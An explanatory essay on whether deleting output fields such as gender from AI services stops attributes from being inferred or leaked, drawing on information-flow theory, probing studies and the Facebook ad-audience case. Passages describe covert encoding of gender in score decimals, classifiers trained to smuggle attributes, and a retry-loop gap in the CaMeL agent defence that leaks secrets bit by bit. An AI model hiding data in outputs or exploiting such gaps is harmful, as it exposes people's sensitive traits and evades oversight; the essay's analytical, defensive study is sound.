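# Can interface restrictions stop an AI system from inferring or leaking forbidden attributes?

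## The question, and the argument for removing an output field

An interface restriction limits what a computer system can accept or return. Companies and lawmakers use such restrictions to stop AI systems from reporting certain facts about people, such as gender, race, health or emotion. In 2022 Microsoft placed one on Azure Face, a cloud service that returns data about the faces in photographs. Other companies' software sends photographs to the service through an API, a set of functions that one program offers to another. Each reply has separate fields for details such as the position of the face and glasses. On 21 June, Microsoft (2022) announced that it was retiring the fields for emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup.

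Microsoft objected to inferring emotion partly on scientific grounds, citing experts inside and outside the company who saw no consensus on what "emotions" are and doubted that inferences from a face hold up across regions, demographic groups and uses. The experts also raised privacy concerns. In a companion notice to customers, Microsoft warned that open access to predictions of any of the sensitive attributes on the list could be misused to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access to the fields that same day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Without applying for access, customers could still use face detection to get the box around a face, its landmarks, the angle of the head, and readings for glasses, blur, exposure, noise and occlusion.

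Microsoft kept the classifiers but restricted who could use them. According to the service's change log, *What's new in Azure Face*, Microsoft had added the emotion field in March 2017 and reported a much better gender field in May 2018. In the 2022 notice, it committed to keep using the withdrawn capabilities in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

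As of 2026, the service still returns much the same detection data, including the pixel coordinates of 27 points on each face. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists only emotion and gender as "retired". It lists age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup as "limited", and customers with a responsible use for them can request access. The change log still lists all seven as retired and, up to March 2026, doesn't record the return of any.

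Suppose a customer asks for the smile field and gets it. The service is now allowed to report whether a face is smiling, but not whether the person is a man or a woman. This smile detector is the running example, with gender as the forbidden attribute and the smile answer as the permitted output. The answer may be a hard label ("smiling") or the score behind it, such as a probability of 0.83. The example also needs an observer who sees the answers and wants to know the person's gender. Anyone with the photograph could simply look at it, so the observer here is an advertising firm that receives only the smile answers from a shop whose cameras send images to the service.

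### What a ban may aim at

"No gender" could mean three things in that shop. A rule against inference would forbid any part of the detector from working out gender, even if the result never left the machine. A rule against revealing would allow any internal calculation, as long as the advertising firm could not learn the shopper's gender. A rule against use would require that gender make no difference to what happens to the shopper, so a man and a woman with the same expression would get the same answer and see the same advertisement.

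A system can satisfy one of these rules and break another. For example, a detector might infer gender to make its decisions fairer, adjusting its threshold so that it errs equally often on women and men. Even if a detector has no internal trace of gender, its output still reveals something about gender if the women in that shop smile more than the men.

Deleting an output field is meant to stop a system from revealing an attribute, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules aimed at inference. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data "to deduce or infer" their race, politics, religious or philosophical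 convictions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples that include a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and a social media platform that classifies people by assumed sexual orientation.

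Both prohibitions are in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left them unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes. The older prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action. Much of the interpretation is therefore open. The guidelines announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*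 are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The smile detector would fare rather well under Article 5. Gender is not on the list in point (g), so a ban on reporting it would have to come from the provider or from some other law. The recitals (the explanatory preamble, here in the text from the Council of the EU) exempt the mere detection of a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The same camera and model can therefore be permitted or prohibited, depending on whether a manager uses the readings to infer emotions.

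The definitions also depend on a system's purpose. An emotion recognition system is one "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and biometric categorisation is defined the same way. On a plain reading, the ban does not cover a smile detector whose internal numbers happen to correlate with race, because the detector has some other purpose. So even a rule written against inference seems to cover only intended inferences.

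In the July 2026 amendment, lawmakers also distinguish between knowing an attribute and letting it affect decisions. A new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as data on race or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must follow safeguards, including deleting the data once the bias is corrected. The amendment allows this because checking whether a system treats two groups alike requires knowing who belongs to each group.

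### The argument in four premises

People who delete a field seldom spell out why the deletion should work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A system with no field for an attribute does not work the attribute out.
2. The permitted answer gives no clue to the attribute.
3. A permitted output carries only its stated meaning.
4. The observer sees nothing but the outputs.

Therefore the observer learns nothing about the attribute.

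The last three premises are enough to establish the conclusion. If the firm sees only the outputs, an output means only "smiling" or "not smiling", and smiling has no connection with gender, then the firm learns nothing about gender, whatever happens inside the model. The premise about the missing field supports a separate, stronger claim, that the system itself has not inferred gender. It also gives some support to the premise about stated meaning, because a system that has not inferred gender can hardly encode it in a score deliberately. But it cannot establish the conclusion alone, since a system that has not inferred gender can still produce outputs that correlate with it.

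For ordinary software, all four are reasonable. A payroll program with no code about religion does not compute anyone's religion, and a programmer can check this by reading the code. A neural network learns its inner steps from examples instead of having a programmer write them. It may pick up proxies (allowed information that correlates with the forbidden attribute) because they help with the permitted task.

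### Bits, entropy and mutual information

"Learns nothing" needs a unit. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Before a fair coin lands, an observer lacks exactly one bit. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten leaves less to find out, because "heads" is already a good guess. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

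H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which comes to 1 bit for the fair coin, about 0.47 bits for the lopsided one, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that an observation brings. With G for gender and S for the smile answer,

I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S),

where H(G|S) is the uncertainty about gender that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the answer. Take 200 shoppers, with invented numbers:

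| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Men | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Before the advertising firm receives an answer, it has one bit of uncertainty about a shopper's gender, and its best guess is right half the time. If the answer is "smiling", the firm guesses "woman" and is right 60% of the time, because sixty of the hundred smiling shoppers are women. The entropy of a 60/40 split is about 0.971 bits. "Not smiling" reverses the split but leaves the same entropy, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.971, or about 0.029 bits per shopper. It would be zero if women and men smiled equally often, and one bit if every woman smiled and no man did.

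A leak of 0.029 bits sounds negligible, and yet it lifts the firm's guess by ten percentage points. It also accumulates. Suppose the firm can tell that the same shopper has come in eleven times, and suppose each visit is an independent draw at the rates in the table. If the firm guesses "woman" whenever smiles are in the majority, it will be right about 75% of the time. (Real shoppers are less obliging. A man who always smiles would fool the firm on every visit, and the twelfth would not help.)

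The detector in this example classifies every face correctly and has no gender field or hidden code. Its smile answer still gives a clue to gender, but only because of how these 200 people behave. Whether the clue matters depends on the population, so inspecting the software won't show whether it does.

### Who or what causes a leak

Nobody in the shop meant to reveal anything, but an observer who knew the table could infer the forbidden attribute from the correlation alone. A leak of this kind is exactly as large as the correlation.

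Other leaks are deliberate. A curious provider might supply a smile detector that runs on the customer's own phone and sends back only a score, but train it so that the score also encodes gender. Even if the provider is honest, an attacker who has tampered with a software library it uses could make the third decimal of each score even for women and odd for men, and neither 0.832 nor 0.833 would look suspicious. Deliberate leaks like these are limited by the channel capacity, the largest number of bits the output can carry per use, rather than by how strongly smiling correlates with gender. One bit is enough to reveal a fact with two possible values.

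Training pressure can also cause a leak that no engineer intended and that none may notice. Suppose the advertising firm's own model receives the smile score, and engineers train the two models together to maximise clicks. If gender helps to predict clicks, training will favour any version of the detector whose score carries some information about gender.

Another observer is an eavesdropper on the same network, who never receives the answers. Encryption hides a message's contents from the eavesdropper, but usually not its length or when it was sent. The premise that the observer sees only the outputs fails in this case.

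Computer scientists have known about deliberate leaks of this sort for half a century. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program on a shared computer. The customer wants the program confined, so that it can work on the data but can't pass any of it to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might save the data somewhere the owner can read it later. It might hide the data in a legitimate message, such as the bill for the service. Or it might use a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the system's load. By alternating between working hard and idling, the program can send ones and zeros to any other program that detects how slowly the machine is running.

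A smile score that hides gender in its last decimal works like Lampson's bill. A covert channel in the strict sense is a path not meant for communication that a sender uses to pass information, and it can carry a surprising amount. In a 1987 study of local networks, Gray Girling pointed out that a sender choosing among 16 addresses passes four bits with each choice, and that choosing among 256 message sizes passes eight more. Neither figure depends on what the messages contain.

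A side channel, by contrast, is an observable by-product, such as response time, that reveals information nobody is deliberately sending. If the smile detector happened to take a few milliseconds longer on faces partly covered by long hair, the delay would give a clue to the person's gender. If a tampered component had inserted the same delay as a signal, it would be a covert channel. An observer who only timed the responses could not tell which it was.

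Searching for such paths one by one has no natural end, because almost anything two programs share can serve as one. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems still required a search for covert storage channels at one grade of assurance and for timing channels at the next. Theorists wanted a single condition that would rule out every path at once, and they settled on noninterference, which means that changing the secret changes nothing the observer can see.

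## What a guarantee would require: independence and limits in bits

### Noninterference and nondeducibility

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, of the research institute SRI, defined noninterference in 1982. They imagined a computer with "high" users, who may handle secrets, and "low" users, who may not. Take the full record of what everyone has typed, strike out what the high users typed, and run the machine again. If the low users see exactly the same output, whatever the record was, the machine is noninterfering. In the notation of John McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), the condition is

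out(u, I) = out(u, I*),

where I is the history of inputs, I* is the same history without the inputs of anyone cleared above user u, and out is what u sees.

For a single program, this means comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues (2026), in *Violet*, illustrate it with three tiny programs, each of which takes a secret whole number h and shows the observer one bit:

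- One program adds h to itself and outputs the remainder after division by 2. The remainder is always 0, so the program satisfies noninterference even though it reads the secret twice.
- Another outputs the remainder of h alone, which gives away whether h is odd.
- The last picks 0 or 1 at random, adds it to h and outputs the remainder. An observer who sees a 1 can't tell an odd h with a 0 added from an even h with a 1 added.

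None of these programs has an output field labelled "h", and the one that reads the secret most often is perfectly safe. Checking which fields exist therefore isn't enough to tell whether a program leaks the secret.

The smile detector receives information about gender through the photograph, not through a separate input. If the whole photograph is the secret, noninterference requires the detector to give the same answer for every photograph, which would make it useless. Deleting the gender field doesn't achieve noninterference, because replacing a smiling woman with a straight-faced man still changes the answer.

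This replacement changes both gender and expression. If only the gender changed, a good smile detector would give the same answer, which matters for a rule against *using* gender. But the advertising firm can't hold expressions fixed, and in the invented shop 60% of the women smile, compared with 40% of the men, so the answers it receives still reveal something about gender.

McLean thought that a correlation alone should not count as a breach of security. His example is a computer that must copy each value into a secret audit log before writing it to a public file. The public file always matches the secret log, but nothing secret has escaped, because the value came from a low user. He concluded that a breach also requires the secret to have causally influenced what low users see. That seems right for military computers, but it is too lenient for a forbidden attribute, since the firm can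 exploit a correlation whatever its cause. Protecting the shopper would require statistical independence, which means that for every possible answer, the probability that the shopper is a woman must be the same after the answer as before. The smile answer fails this test because it changes that probability.

David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition, nondeducibility, which requires only that no output ever lets the observer rule out a possible value of the secret. As McLean writes it,

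if p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0, then p(H | L) > 0,

where H is a value of the secret and L is an output. As Ascari and colleagues note, the two conditions coincide for deterministic systems. So if the whole photograph is the secret, the smile detector fails both, because the answer "smiling" rules out every photograph of a straight face.

If only gender is secret, the hard label passes Sutherland's nondeducibility test, because women and men both receive each answer and so neither answer rules out either gender. But the label would also pass in a shop where 99% of the women and 1% of the men smiled, and there the firm could guess gender correctly 99% of the time. McLean's own model excludes such cases, in which the observer gains "probabilistic knowledge" without being able to eliminate any possibility. A score may fail even Sutherland's test. If the detector gives a score of 0.97 only to women,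 a firm that receives that score can rule out men. Deleting the gender field therefore guarantees neither property, and nondeducibility would be a weak guarantee even if it held.

### Deciding what to release

Since full noninterference would make most systems useless, designers have to release some information on purpose. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a database of secret salaries that must still report the average. Another is a password checker, since even a failed login lets the attacker rule out one password.

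Declassification is the deliberate, rule-governed release of information derived from a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands classify the rules by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that addresses only one of these can fail badly. For example, a policy might let a shop's record of each purchase show at most four digits of a credit card number. An attacker who can choose which four could collect all sixteen digits from four purchases.

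The same questions apply to the smile detector. For "what", the provider might release the hard label and withhold the score. "Who" matters because the firm must not be able to influence what is released. If it could set the threshold at which a score counts as a smile, it could resubmit one photograph at different thresholds, halving the range each time, and find the score to three decimals in ten tries. For "where", the provider could let only one component send out the label, so that error messages and log files don't carry extra details. "When" includes how often, because repeated visits from the same shopper make the firm's guess more accurate.

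Ascari and colleagues use conditional independence to check that a release goes no further than the policy allows. Among all runs in which the system released the same permitted value, everything else the observer sees must be independent of the secret. In their example, the policy permits the release of a number's last two bits, and the program outputs only the last one. The program passes because someone who already knows both bits learns nothing from seeing one of them.

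For the shop, the check would start with all the shoppers the detector reported as "smiling". If anything else that reaches the firm, such as the decimals of a score or the delay before the reply, differs between the women and the men in that group, the detector is revealing more than whether someone is smiling. The check doesn't count what the "smiling" answer itself reveals about gender, because the policy already permits that.

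Policymakers can easily permit more disclosure than they intended. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a definition of security under which a program may publish a password's hash, a scrambled version that is meant to be hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, the definition also lets the program print the password itself. The hash already determines the password in principle, so printing it counts as revealing nothing new.

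### Measuring a leak by guesses

If a system is allowed to release some information about a secret, its designer needs to know how much. The traditional measure is mutual information, but Geoffrey Smith showed in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that it can be a poor guide to the risk that an observer will guess the secret in one try.

One of his examples, applied to a random 128-bit key, compares two programs. The first prints the entire key if its last three bits are zeros and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first reveals the whole key one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has only one chance in 2¹¹¹ of guessing the remaining bits.

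Smith's alternative starts from the guess itself. The vulnerability of a secret H is the probability that the observer's best single guess is right:

V(H) = max P(H = h), taken over all values h.

After seeing an output L, the observer may make a different guess for each output. The overall chance of success is then

V(H|L) = Σ max P(L = l | H = h) P(H = h),

where the sum has one term for each output l, and each term uses the value h that makes it largest. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

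log₂ [V(H|L) / V(H)].

One bit of leakage means the observer's chance of guessing correctly has doubled. In the shop it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, so the smile answer leaks about 0.26 bits by this measure. That is nine times the 0.029 bits of mutual information for the same shoppers and answers.

The guessing measure also has a limitation, because zero leakage on one population does not establish independence. Suppose 80 of 100 shoppers are women, with the same smiling rates as before. The firm's best guess is "woman" whatever the detector reports, and it is right 80% of the time with or without the detector, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the probability that a shopper is a woman is now about 86% if she or he is smiling and about 73% if not. A firm that wanted to show an advertisement mainly to men could use that difference.

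### The factor-N bound

The great advantage of Smith's measure is that it yields a simple limit. If an output has N possible values, seeing it can multiply the observer's chance of a correct guess by at most N:

V(H|L) ≤ N · V(H).

V(H|L) is a sum of N terms, one per output. In each term, the probability of the output given the secret is at most 1, so the term can't exceed the largest P(H = h), which is V(H). The sum is therefore at most N times V(H).

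There is also a more intuitive argument. An observer who sees nothing could pick one of the N outputs at random and guess as if they had seen it. The pick will match the real output one time in N, so this blind observer succeeds at least 1/N as often as one who sees the output. The blind observer can't do better than the best possible blind guess, so seeing the output improves the chance of guessing correctly by at most a factor of N.

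Smith proves that the factor is exactly N when the program is deterministic and all values of the secret are equally likely. In other cases it may be smaller but never larger. The limit doesn't depend on the model's training or the observer's computing power.

N has to count every outcome the observer can tell apart. If a yes-or-no answer can arrive after any of ten distinguishable delays, N is 20 instead of 2. Repeated answers also multiply N, since k yes-or-no answers can come in 2ᵏ combinations.

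The questions determine whether an observer can get the full benefit of those combinations. Smith compares a password checker with a program that reveals whether the secret is larger than a number the attacker chooses. By his measure, a single check of either kind can leak one bit. But twenty password attempts can divide the possible secrets into only 21 groups, while twenty well-chosen comparisons can divide them into about a million. A designer who knows only that each answer is one bit long has to assume that twenty answers could separate the secrets into about a million groups.

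### Small secrets

The same bound gives very different protection to different secrets. The table assumes that all values of each secret are equally likely.

| Secret | Chance of a correct guess beforehand | Most it can be after one yes-or-no answer | Most it can be after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁷ | 1 in 2¹²⁵ |
| One of eight moods | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Gender, as one of two values | 50% | 100% | 100% |

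A one-bit output is an excellent safeguard for the key. Doubling a chance of roughly 3 in 10³⁹ leaves it negligible, and an attacker would need very many more answers to have a realistic chance of guessing the key. For gender, the bound on guessing correctly is 100%, so it doesn't rule out complete disclosure.

Forbidden attributes nearly always contain very little information. Whether a person has a certain illness is at most one bit, and identifying their religion or ethnic group from even a fairly detailed list takes only a few.

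It also matters whose secret is at stake, because a release can protect a group's records quite well and still expose its members. Smith considers an election in which each voter is equally likely to choose either of two candidates and the system publishes only the totals. With six voters, an observer who sees the totals can guess the complete set of votes with probability 7/64, or about 11%. But an observer who cares about one particular voter can guess that this person voted with the majority and be right about 66% of the time.

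Even a very small output can leak a forbidden attribute, because a single "yes" may reveal the whole secret. Security engineers sometimes treat small outputs as harmless. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses FIDES, a system for protecting AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads data and uses tools. FIDES has an option that lets yes-or-no values and choices from short lists past a security policy, on the grounds that their influence is bounded, though its developers left the option off in their own evaluation. This reasoning works when the danger is that an attacker's text will take over the agent, because a single "yes" can't contain many instructions, but it would fail for a forbidden attribute.

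### Living with slow leaks

In its 1985 criteria, the US Defense Department also tried to decide how fast a leak could be before it mattered. The criteria included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which accepted that designers could not remove every covert channel from a shared computer. Slowing a channel down often slowed the computer for its legitimate users too, so the guideline set rough thresholds:

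- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counted as high-bandwidth. Many terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak as fast as an ordinary device could print.
- Below one bit per second, a channel was acceptable in most settings.
- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should, where possible, let administrators audit the channel's use.

These thresholds make sense for large files. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte document would take about three months to leak. A 128-bit key would take just over two minutes, and a shopper's gender would take one second. Even at the audit threshold of one bit every ten seconds, a channel could leak the gender of 8,640 people a day.

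*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel that has zero capacity but can still leak a short message. Its first bit takes one clock tick to send, the second takes two, the third four, and the delay keeps doubling. Capacity is the long-run average rate, which falls towards zero bits per tick as the delays grow. Yet the first four bits arrive without error within 15 ticks. The paper therefore proposes a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The criterion specifies how long a message the designer is worried about, how quickly it could get out, and how accurately it would arrive. For gender the relevant length is one bit, which this channel sends in one tick.

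The later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from systems that fail only if the leak continues at a high enough rate. For each individual, a service with a forbidden attribute is the first kind of system.

A low bit rate therefore can't protect a small secret by itself. The output must either be independent of the attribute or contain enough noise that the observer can't rely on it. For example, if code outside the smile detector replaced the label with a fair coin flip half the time (a form of randomised response), one answer could raise the firm's success rate to at most 75%, whatever the model had encoded.

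Noise also slows legitimate work, though. Moskowitz and Kang calculated by how much for a database in which an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. A spy with high clearance can signal to a low user by vetoing updates or letting them pass. Random vetoes by the system would blur the signal, but they would also block legitimate updates. With 15 users and a random veto rate of 10% per user, an update needs about five attempts on average. At 35%, it needs about 640.

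### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from limits

Engineers with a working smile detector can estimate its leakage by attacking it. They collect its scores for shoppers whose gender they know, train a second model to predict gender from the scores, and test that model on new shoppers. Suppose it is right for 75% of 1,000 new shoppers, when blind guessing would be right for half. That accuracy, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, gives a lower bound on the leak, because a better attack might predict gender more accurately.

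A failed attack proves much less. The attacking model may be the wrong kind. If a detector hid gender in whether the third decimal of its scores was odd or even, a tester who fitted a smooth curve to the scores would probably find nothing, while one who looked at that digit would be right every time. The test may also be weaker than a real attack. Engineers who try the attack on one answer per shopper will not discover what a firm can learn from repeated visits.

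A structural restriction gives an upper bound instead. If a few lines of code outside the model reduce every score to "smiling" or "not smiling", one answer can at most double the observer's chance of a correct guess. This holds however clever the attacker is and however the model works, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. In the shop, the obvious strategy already guesses gender correctly 60% of the time, and the one-bit limit permits 100%. Without noise or reliable knowledge of how the answers depend on gender, an engineer can't say where between the two a new detector falls.

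An upper bound also covers only the outputs that engineers include in it. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, a well-known defence for AI agents. CaMeL tracks secret data inside the interpreter that runs the agent's code, but it doesn't track the ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Whether the security check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. An attacker who can keep triggering retries can extract the entire secret bit by bit, and a one-bit secret would take only one attempt.

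## Why the inference survives when its output field is removed

People who delete a system's gender field usually assume that the system then does not infer gender. Researchers can test this assumption on a neural network by examining the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes the list to the next layer. To look for an attribute in a representation, researchers train a second model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the numbers. Engineers can test the smile scores for leaks in much the same way.

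### Networks that learn more than their task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, ran this test on networks with simple tasks. One network judged gender from a set of 23,000 small face photographs. Race had almost no correlation with gender in these photographs, so the network had no obvious reason to keep track of it. The probe saw only the last layer before the answer, by which point the network has had every chance to discard what its task does not need. It still named the right race for 62% of new faces. Other networks gave similar results:

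| The network's task | What the probe looked for | Always guessing the commonest value | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people it is | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records without age | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Age, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors wrote it | 6.9% | 38.5% |

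Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They also trained the gender network on faces of a single race, and the probe's accuracy hardly changed, staying between 60.8% and 62.0% whichever race they used. This seems to happen partly because early layers learn general-purpose features. When they compared a network trained for gender with one trained for race, the early layers of the two had learned very similar features. They suggest that there may be no set of features that is good enough to determine a face's gender but useless for determining its race.

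Overlearning matters most when somebody other than the owner of the photograph can get at the representation. Some services run the first layers of a network on the customer's phone and the rest in the cloud, so that the photograph itself never leaves the phone. Whoever receives the numbers can run a probe on them. A company can also put a new last layer on an old network and retrain it for a different purpose. With a training set only 4% as large as the original, a converted gender network identified individuals with an accuracy 15 percentage points higher than a network trained from scratch. (The same trick gained almost nothing on the medical records.)

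### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe nobody can do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still did well on images from other hospitals.

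Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the proxy and could not find it. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together gave only 0.65. The signal also survived heavy degradation of the images. Networks did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and they did well on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

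These networks were trained to predict race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not that a diagnostic network would learn it. The team's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), includes a more direct test that is missing from the published article's tables. The team froze a network trained only to detect disease and replaced its last layer with a new one that predicted race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

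Some studies have found weaker results for race. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which race prediction reached an AUC of only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did worse on it at other institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. How well a network infers an attribute therefore depends on the attribute and the kind of image.

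Newer models also encode demographic attributes. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images and concluded that the model encoded sex, age and race "beyond human levels". In November 2026, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari) probed three pretrained image networks, none of which has an output for race. The AUC was between 0.68 and 0.78 for race and between 0.89 and 1.00 for sex. One was a general-purpose network rather than a medical one, and it still scored 0.76 for race and 0.98 for sex.

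### Did the network infer it, or did the probe?

In all these experiments, the network may merely have failed to discard information about race that was already in the photograph. A representation can't contain more about race than the photograph it came from, and the probe does the last step of turning numbers into "Black" or "White". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the accuracy that a predictor can reach from some simple part of the input without the network. Song and Shmatikov compared their probe with always guessing the most common race, which is much easier to beat than a probe of the raw pixels would have been.

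The choice of baseline makes a big difference for language models. Garg re-examined a well-known claim that they represent their users' demographics, and found that the users' wording alone predicted age and gender almost as well as the probe did. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) also found only modest signs of such knowledge. Probes of two families of language models generally beat the baselines, but only in some of the later layers. When the researchers asked another model, Kimi, to guess users' attributes from their conversations, it beat always guessing the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

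A model may well be able to infer an attribute even if it doesn't do so unprompted. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes an experiment with chat histories from which the researchers had removed everything that users explicitly disclosed about themselves. They asked an open-weight language model, Llama 3.3, to infer the users' attributes. It scored 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, where 1 is perfect, while always guessing the most common group scored 0.52 and 0.26. For half the users whose gender it got right, it settled on the answer within the first 5% of their messages. It partly relied on stereotypes, though. When users came from countries outside the study's list, 91% of its valid guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom.

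Some networks also appear to use what they encode. Askari and Golnari found that a diagnostic model mislabeled sick patients as healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. Erasing the demographic information that a simple probe could read shrank this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. On another network, the gap shrank only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. They repeated each experiment only three times, so the sizes are rough, but it would be surprising for the gap to shrink at all if the model's predictions didn't depend on age.

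A missing gender field therefore doesn't show that a network has no information about gender. The network may still represent gender internally and use it, and deleting the field prevents neither. Whether this counts as "inferring" gender under a strict rule depends on whether the rule covers information that is merely available inside the model. The advertising firm, however, sees only the network's answers about smiling.

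### What a truthful answer gives away

The next premise is that the permitted answer gives no clue to the forbidden attribute. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, give the figures to test it on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs with labels for smiling and other attributes. Most of their paper is about classifiers deliberately trained to smuggle attributes out, but this table only counts photographs:

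| | Not smiling | Smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth closed | 0.386 | 0.122 | 0.508 |
| Mouth open | 0.103 | 0.389 | 0.492 |

An observer who knows these proportions but nothing about a particular photograph should guess "closed", and will be right 50.8% of the time. If a perfect smile detector reports its answer, the observer can guess "closed" for "not smiling" and "open" for "smiling". These guesses are right for 38.6% and 38.9% of all photographs respectively, or 77.5% in total, even though the detector's answer contains no hidden code. The answer carries 0.231 bits of information about whether the mouth is open.

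Gender is harder to guess from a smile. Two thirds of the photographs are of women, who smile in 56% of theirs, while men smile in 41%, close to the 60% and 40% in the invented shop. A smile raises the chance that the person is a woman from 67% to 73%, and a straight face lowers it to 60%. "Woman" is the best guess either way, so the observer's success rate stays at 66.7%. In a shop with equal numbers of men and women who smiled at these rates, knowing whether someone smiled would raise the success rate from 50% to about 58%.

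Real detectors make mistakes and return scores, so Malekzadeh and colleagues also trained an ordinary smile classifier that wasn't designed to leak anything. It was about 92% accurate. From its scores, an attacker could guess whether the mouth was open with 79.6% accuracy and gender with 68.2% accuracy. Both figures are slightly higher than a perfect label would give, possibly because a wide, open-mouthed grin gets a higher score than a faint smile. But the proportions in the table come from the training photographs, so part of the difference may be chance.

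Other permitted questions reveal more. An ordinary hair-colour classifier let the attacker guess gender with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 66% for always guessing "woman".

### Facebook's audiences without gender or age

A smile is a weak proxy for gender, but a system with thousands of inputs can combine many weak proxies into a strong one. Facebook provided an unusually good test of this because for a while it offered the same tool with and without the sensitive information.

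Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Under the March 2019 settlement, Facebook had to offer a modified version of the tool for housing, job and credit ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or whom users were "interested in".

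In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two versions in autumn 2019. They made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include gender and age, and gave each list to both versions. Each version returned an audience of about 1% of the American population. They then paid to show the same ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and used Facebook's own statistics to find out who had seen it.

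When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad were women with the ordinary tool and 91.2% with the modified tool. When it contained only men, the audience was more than 99% male with the ordinary tool and more than 95% male with the modified one. The results for age were similar. When everyone on the list was between 18 and 24, the average viewer was about 22 with either tool.

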